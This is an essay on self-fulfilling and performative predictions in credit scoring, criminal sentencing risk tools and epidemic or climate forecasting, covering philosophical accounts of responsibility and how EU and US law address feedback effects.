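Their argument starts from the intentions of the people involved. A forecaster wants to find out what will probably happen. Someone who uses the forecast wants to treat an uncertain outcome as settled and plan around it. So neither intends to cause the outcome.

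Both can also make a *process mistake*, which means treating something as independent of their joint activity when that activity influences it. For example, the Oak School teachers thought a test had revealed how much certain children would improve, but the improvement depended partly on their own teaching.

This leaves nobody ready to answer for the result. The forecaster says she only predicted it, and the user says he only relied on the forecast. Both are sincere, and either reply would be a good defense if their actions had not affected the outcome. King and Mertens therefore think it may not be entirely reasonable to demand a justification from either.

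A self-fulfilling prediction looks correct, so usually nobody will demand an explanation. Its apparent success can also lead an institution to rely more heavily on the forecasts, which King and Mertens call a *credibility feedback loop*. This loop doesn't require retraining, since the user's confidence can grow while the forecasts stay the same. It also strengthens whatever first made people trust the source, even if that was a prejudice.

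Common business advice makes process mistakes harder to catch. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that tells companies to separate their statisticians from the managers who use the results. In its example, analysts at an industrial company forecast how many workers would be available, and managers saw only a simple display of staffing needs and actions to take. Suppose those managers respond to a forecast shortage by ordering overtime, and exhausted workers then call in sick. The absences will make the forecast look correct to both the analysts and the managers, and neither group will see the whole process.

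### Credit scores and the problem of many hands

Philosophers call it the *problem of many hands* when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. A complete record of who did what would do much to solve this problem, but it would not correct a process mistake, because the people involved would still misunderstand the effects of their actions. A process mistake can also occur when only one person is involved.

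Suppose a lender both scores its customers and sets their interest rates. It lends $100 for a year to each of 100 people it considers risky, and anyone who defaults repays nothing. At 20% interest, 12 people default and the lender earns $560. The lender defends this rate by saying that, with 12 defaults, it would have lost $320 at 10%. The arithmetic is right, but the lender is assuming that the same number of people would have defaulted at the lower rate. If only five would have, it would have earned $450.

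Correcting this mistake may not help the borrowers, because the lender still earns more at 20% and may keep that rate. But it can no longer claim it had no alternative, and must defend a decision that earns it an extra $110 and leads to seven more defaults.

If a separate company produces the scores, each firm has an excuse. The scoring company can say 12% was accurate, and the lender can say it charged what the risk required. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom King and Mertens quote, argued that scores need a moral justification if they help create the financial distress they supposedly only indicate.

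King and Mertens may be too generous to the people who make these mistakes. We normally hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen, whether or not they intended it. A process mistake excuses a lender only if the mistake was reasonable, which is hard to argue when scholars have warned about self-fulfilling credit scores for years. King and Mertens compare these mistakes to implicit bias, where people may not be fully accountable for attitudes they are unaware of but can still try to become aware of them. This seems right for a teacher with a list of names, but a large lender has analysts who could look for the effect, so an ordinary negligence standard would fit the lender better.

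### Explaining what a tool does in its setting

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers and users to have a duty to find out about such effects. Researchers in explainable AI usually try to explain which facts a model uses and how heavily it weighs them, which is the information Loomis wanted about COMPAS. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's standard, *explainability-in-context*, also requires an account of where the model's data came from, how its scores change decisions, and how those decisions change the outcomes it predicts.

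A tool can meet either standard without meeting the other. Anyone with Virginia's sentencing form could see how the points added up, but not whether a longer sentence would lead to more crime. A randomised trial could show a model's effects even if its workings were secret.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that developers should supply separate forecasts for different types and lengths of sentence, and should be accountable for harm that results if they don't. They also argue that before using a tool, courts should demand an audit of how its predictions affect outcomes, and that judges should consider those effects when choosing a sentence. Defence lawyers could use the separate forecasts to argue that a prediction may fulfil itself, and that relying on it would therefore violate due process.

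In their 2023 draft, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen wanted only causes of reoffending that don't depend on the prediction to influence a risk assessment. In the published version, they ask developers to distinguish effects that depend on the prediction from those that don't, include both, and tell users about them. They are also more cautious about blame. They ended the draft by declaring that developers and users were violating their duties, but in the published paper they find "reasons to think" that they are.

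The published standard is better. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending on probation and a 45% chance after prison. The draft's rule would exclude the extra 15 points because they come from the sentence, so a judge considering prison would not learn that it was likely to raise the defendant's risk. It is also unclear what a defendant's risk apart from any sentence would be, since every convicted person receives one. A judge could still misread the fuller information by taking the 45% as a sign that the defendant is dangerous and should stay in prison longer.

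Some performative effects are welcome. A low score might keep someone out of a prison that would have made them more likely to offend, and a rule against all performative effects would prevent that benefit. In the draft, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen replied that their standard only requires people to understand performative effects, not to reduce them. In the published reply, they commit to reducing effects that almost everyone considers harmful, such as self-fulfilling predictions of crime. They leave other cases to a wider debate about what criminal justice is for.

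The burden on developers is a more serious difficulty. If they must establish how each sentence affects each kind of defendant, they may decide not to build the tools, and courts would lose any benefits. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen answer that they don't want a moratorium, and that courts may use a tool before it meets the full standard. They add that a tool's effects may be much easier to trace than those of a judge's private opinion, so courts could do better than they do now.

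This reply makes the duty feasible but weak. If a court can use a tool while its effects are unknown, the developer only has to show "sincere efforts" and could go on making them indefinitely. A state could instead approve a tool for a fixed period, say five years, and renew the approval only if someone had measured the tool's effects in that time. States are also better placed than individual courts to measure these effects, because doing so requires many defendants.

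In their 2025 call for action, Khosrowi and colleagues extend responsibility beyond developers and users to regulators and policymakers. Involving regulators makes sense because a company has little reason to pay for a study that might show its product causes crime. Khosrowi and colleagues also ask researchers on algorithmic fairness to draw on both computer science and philosophy.

### Should courts sentence people on predictions?

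These proposals assume that courts will keep using risk scores. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that courts and police should not base punishment or searches on statistical predictions of crime. One of his reasons was that doing so can create a feedback loop, like the one in predictive policing, that raises a group's share of arrests and prisoners above its share of offending.

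Retributivists object for a different reason. They believe a sentence should be what the crime deserves, and that nobody deserves extra punishment for a crime they haven't committed. This would rule out risk scores at sentencing even if the scores were perfectly accurate and affected nobody's behaviour. Evidence about whether the scores affect behaviour can't refute this objection, though it could strengthen it. If prison makes someone more likely to offend, a court that adds prison time because of a risk score is punishing them for a predicted crime while making that crime more likely.

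Many influential theories of sentencing are less strict, as Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out. Under some, a sentence is justified by its consequences, so courts may consider risk. Others combine consequences with desert, for example by using desert to set the upper and lower limits of a sentence and letting the judge consider risk within them. Under a mixed theory, a court might use low risk scores to shorten sentences but not use high scores to lengthen them. Virginia's experience with its risk assessment tool for nonviolent offenders suggests that this would be difficult.

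The main defence of risk scores is that judges make predictions anyway, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen note that any bias in a judge's private opinion is hard to examine. Researchers can at least compare a risk score with the sentence and with what happened later. This is a good reply to people who want to abolish scores because their effects are hidden, as long as somebody makes the comparison. It doesn't address the objection of a retributivist, who would object to the judge's private prediction as well.

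The philosopher Carissa Véliz claims in *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions about people work as exercises of power. The claim applies to judges and software alike, and credit scoring is a good example. A lender that predicts an applicant will default also decides what she can afford to do next, and she has no comparable influence over the lender. If predictions exercise power in this way, accuracy alone can't justify them, just as correctly guessing someone's future wouldn't entitle a stranger to arrange it.

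Not every prediction has such power. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast of a bank failure has little if few people hear it and few of those believe it. He also suggests that breaking up concentrations of this power may sometimes require more performative effects. For instance, a rival forecast that people take seriously could weaken the influence of a dominant one. Monopoly is therefore a greater concern than influence itself. If one lender misjudges a borrower, the borrower can go to another unless every lender buys the same score.

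### Choosing a forecast for its effects

In the cases so far, nobody set out to make a prediction come true or to keep it from coming true. But an institution that knows its forecasts influence people could choose which forecasts to publish based on their effect. For example, a health agency might publish its most pessimistic forecast of an epidemic so that people stay at home.

Many Covid models overestimated infections, partly because people who heard the forecasts became more careful. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argued in 2021 that we may praise a model afterwards for this effect, but that scientists shouldn't choose a model in order to produce it. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that influencing behaviour is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argued that social distancing does harm as well as good, and that scientists who publish an unlikely worst case to frighten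 people are making that trade-off for everyone else instead of helping them make it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, tries to say exactly what would be wrong with it. He defines paternalism as making decisions for other people without their consent, supposedly for their own good, whether or not they agree that it is good for them. The health agency would be paternalistic, and he identifies four further wrongs it might commit: disguising an attempt to change behaviour as a forecast, taking over a decision that belongs to elected politicians, giving a misleading picture of the epidemic, and imposing an outcome that some people have good reasons to reject.

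Steering can avoid these wrongs if it is open and the institution has the authority to do it. Central banks are supposed to influence what people expect about inflation, so they can publish forecasts partly for that purpose. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Economists who design auctions also use models to bring about the bidding those models describe, usually at a government's request. Ortmann does not consider this paternalistic.

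He then argues that even concealed steering can be justified when nobody can avoid influencing the outcome. His example is the *tragedy of the commons*, a model in which each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The UN's climate panel stated in 2014, with "high confidence", that climate change has this structure. The philosopher Matthew Kopec suggests that the model may be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it conclude that cutting emissions is pointless. Other models give more reason for hope because they include repeated dealings in which cooperation can develop, or benefits such as cheaper energy and less dependence on imported oil. Ortmann argues that the available evidence doesn't settle which model is right.

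If Kopec is correct, scientists can keep using the model, switch to a different one, or stop publishing models. All three options affect how much governments cooperate, and nobody can get the consent of everyone involved. Ortmann concludes that scientists cannot avoid making a paternalistic choice, so at least one of the options must be justified.

The argument shows that scientists can't escape responsibility by claiming to be neutral, as King and Mertens also say of forecasters, but it doesn't justify hiding what they are doing. Ortmann says disclosure isn't always practical, for example in a short summary for policymakers. But one sentence is enough to disclose that the choice of model may affect cooperation. His definition of paternalism is also very broad. Governments constantly make decisions for people who haven't individually consented, and this is usually acceptable because voters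 can remove the government. Scientists need that kind of authorisation more than they need everyone's consent.

Ortmann discusses four ways for scientists to avoid the problem and finds none of them sufficient. The first is to judge a model's effects only afterwards, but this requires scientists who can foresee an effect to act as if they couldn't. The second is to include people's reactions in the model. That may improve the forecast, but the new forecast will also influence people. The third, proposed by Khosrowi, is for modellers to make the same choices whatever outcome they prefer. Ortmann thinks this leads to the same wilful ignorance as the first. The fourth is to publish only conditional forecasts, such as "if 10% of customers withdraw their money, the bank will fail". Even this can make customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to make the bank fail.

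Steering is easiest to defend when any of several forecasts would come true if published. For the newspaper's bank, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run were both self-consistent, and a central bank that published the 10% forecast would be steering without misleading anyone. It could even announce why it had chosen that figure. Depositors who knew the reason could still believe the forecast, because it would be correct if enough of them did. This counts against King and Mertens's claim that a prediction is no longer really a prediction once everybody knows it is meant to bring about its own outcome. A health agency that exaggerates an epidemic could not explain its reasons so freely, since people would stop believing the forecast. An institution's willingness to disclose its reasons is therefore a useful test of whether it is steering people honestly.

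### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and predicting whether a particular person will offend. Under *Article 15* (European Commission), developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

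This clause covers less than it seems to. Virginia's checklist did not keep learning, so the clause would not apply to a tool like it, even though a criminal sentence could raise a person's next score. It might also not apply to a bank that replaces its model each year with a newly trained one. The clause concerns biased outputs, but even a well-calibrated score can cause the defaults it predicts. Software like PredPol's, where the feedback loop is easiest to see, appears to fall outside the high-risk list because the list's policing entries concern people rather than places. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but a self-fulfilling prediction can satisfy that requirement.

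In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these rules, which they say scholars had given little attention. Article 10, also a rule about bias, may fill part of the gap for models that developers retrain and release again. It requires developers to check training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

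Article 27 comes closer to explainability-in-context. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies will have to assess how it could harm the people it affects, and so will companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An honest assessment of a credit score would have to consider whether higher interest rates cause defaults, although the article doesn't require anyone to measure this. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but the right doesn't extend to how that decision affects their lives afterward.

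Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 10, 15 and 27, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the right to an explanation will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

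Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, or tools that help officials assess someone's involvement in a crime when they already have verifiable facts linking that person to it. It prevents some self-fulfilling predictions, but only because it bans making them. It applies regardless of a system's accuracy or effects. It therefore resembles the retributive objection, since it protects people from being treated as criminals because of what they are like instead of what they have done.

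Article 5 also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system rather than its purpose. But it would be hard to apply to a recommendation system that gradually changed people's tastes without deceiving them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to make fully automated decisions with serious consequences for a person only in limited circumstances. In most of those cases, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The court worried that there would otherwise be a gap in legal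 protection between the agency and the lender, very close to the gap that King and Mertens describe. The ruling prevents an agency from escaping Article 22 by saying that it only made a prediction. Article 22 lets people challenge the decision, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for a default that the decision later causes. It also doesn't cover police and criminal courts, which come under a separate directive.

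The Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating effects. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks from their design and algorithms. These include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The companies must then reduce these risks, for instance by changing their recommendation systems, and pay for independent audits. They must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

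These duties cover performative effects without using the term, because a company must consider whether its recommendations change people even if every recommendation is accurate. But the company makes the first assessment itself and can report that the evidence is inconclusive, as much of the evidence on political attitudes is. Regulators also find it easier to prove a failure of transparency than such an effect. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

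### What American law covers

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and lets people dispute mistakes in their files. But if a high interest rate leads a borrower to default, her file records the default correctly, so she has no mistake to dispute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. An applicant may learn that her debts were too high, but not how the refusal is likely to affect her finances.

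State and city rules mostly concern bias or transparency. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for differences in selection rates by sex and race. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Idaho requires the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to be open to the public. From January 2027, California regulations will require businesses that use automated tools for decisions such as lending and hiring to notify people, explain how the tools work and, in many cases, let them opt out. Similarly, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's warnings to judges about COMPAS cover the score's limitations but not what the resulting sentence may do.

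Disparate-impact law considers effects on groups, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The same month, the White House budget office told agencies to assess the likely impact of AI systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring them for harm. An agency could follow these instructions by tracking what happens to people after they receive a high score, as explainability-in-context would require. But the instructions apply only to federal agencies, so they don't cover the state courts that impose most American criminal sentences.
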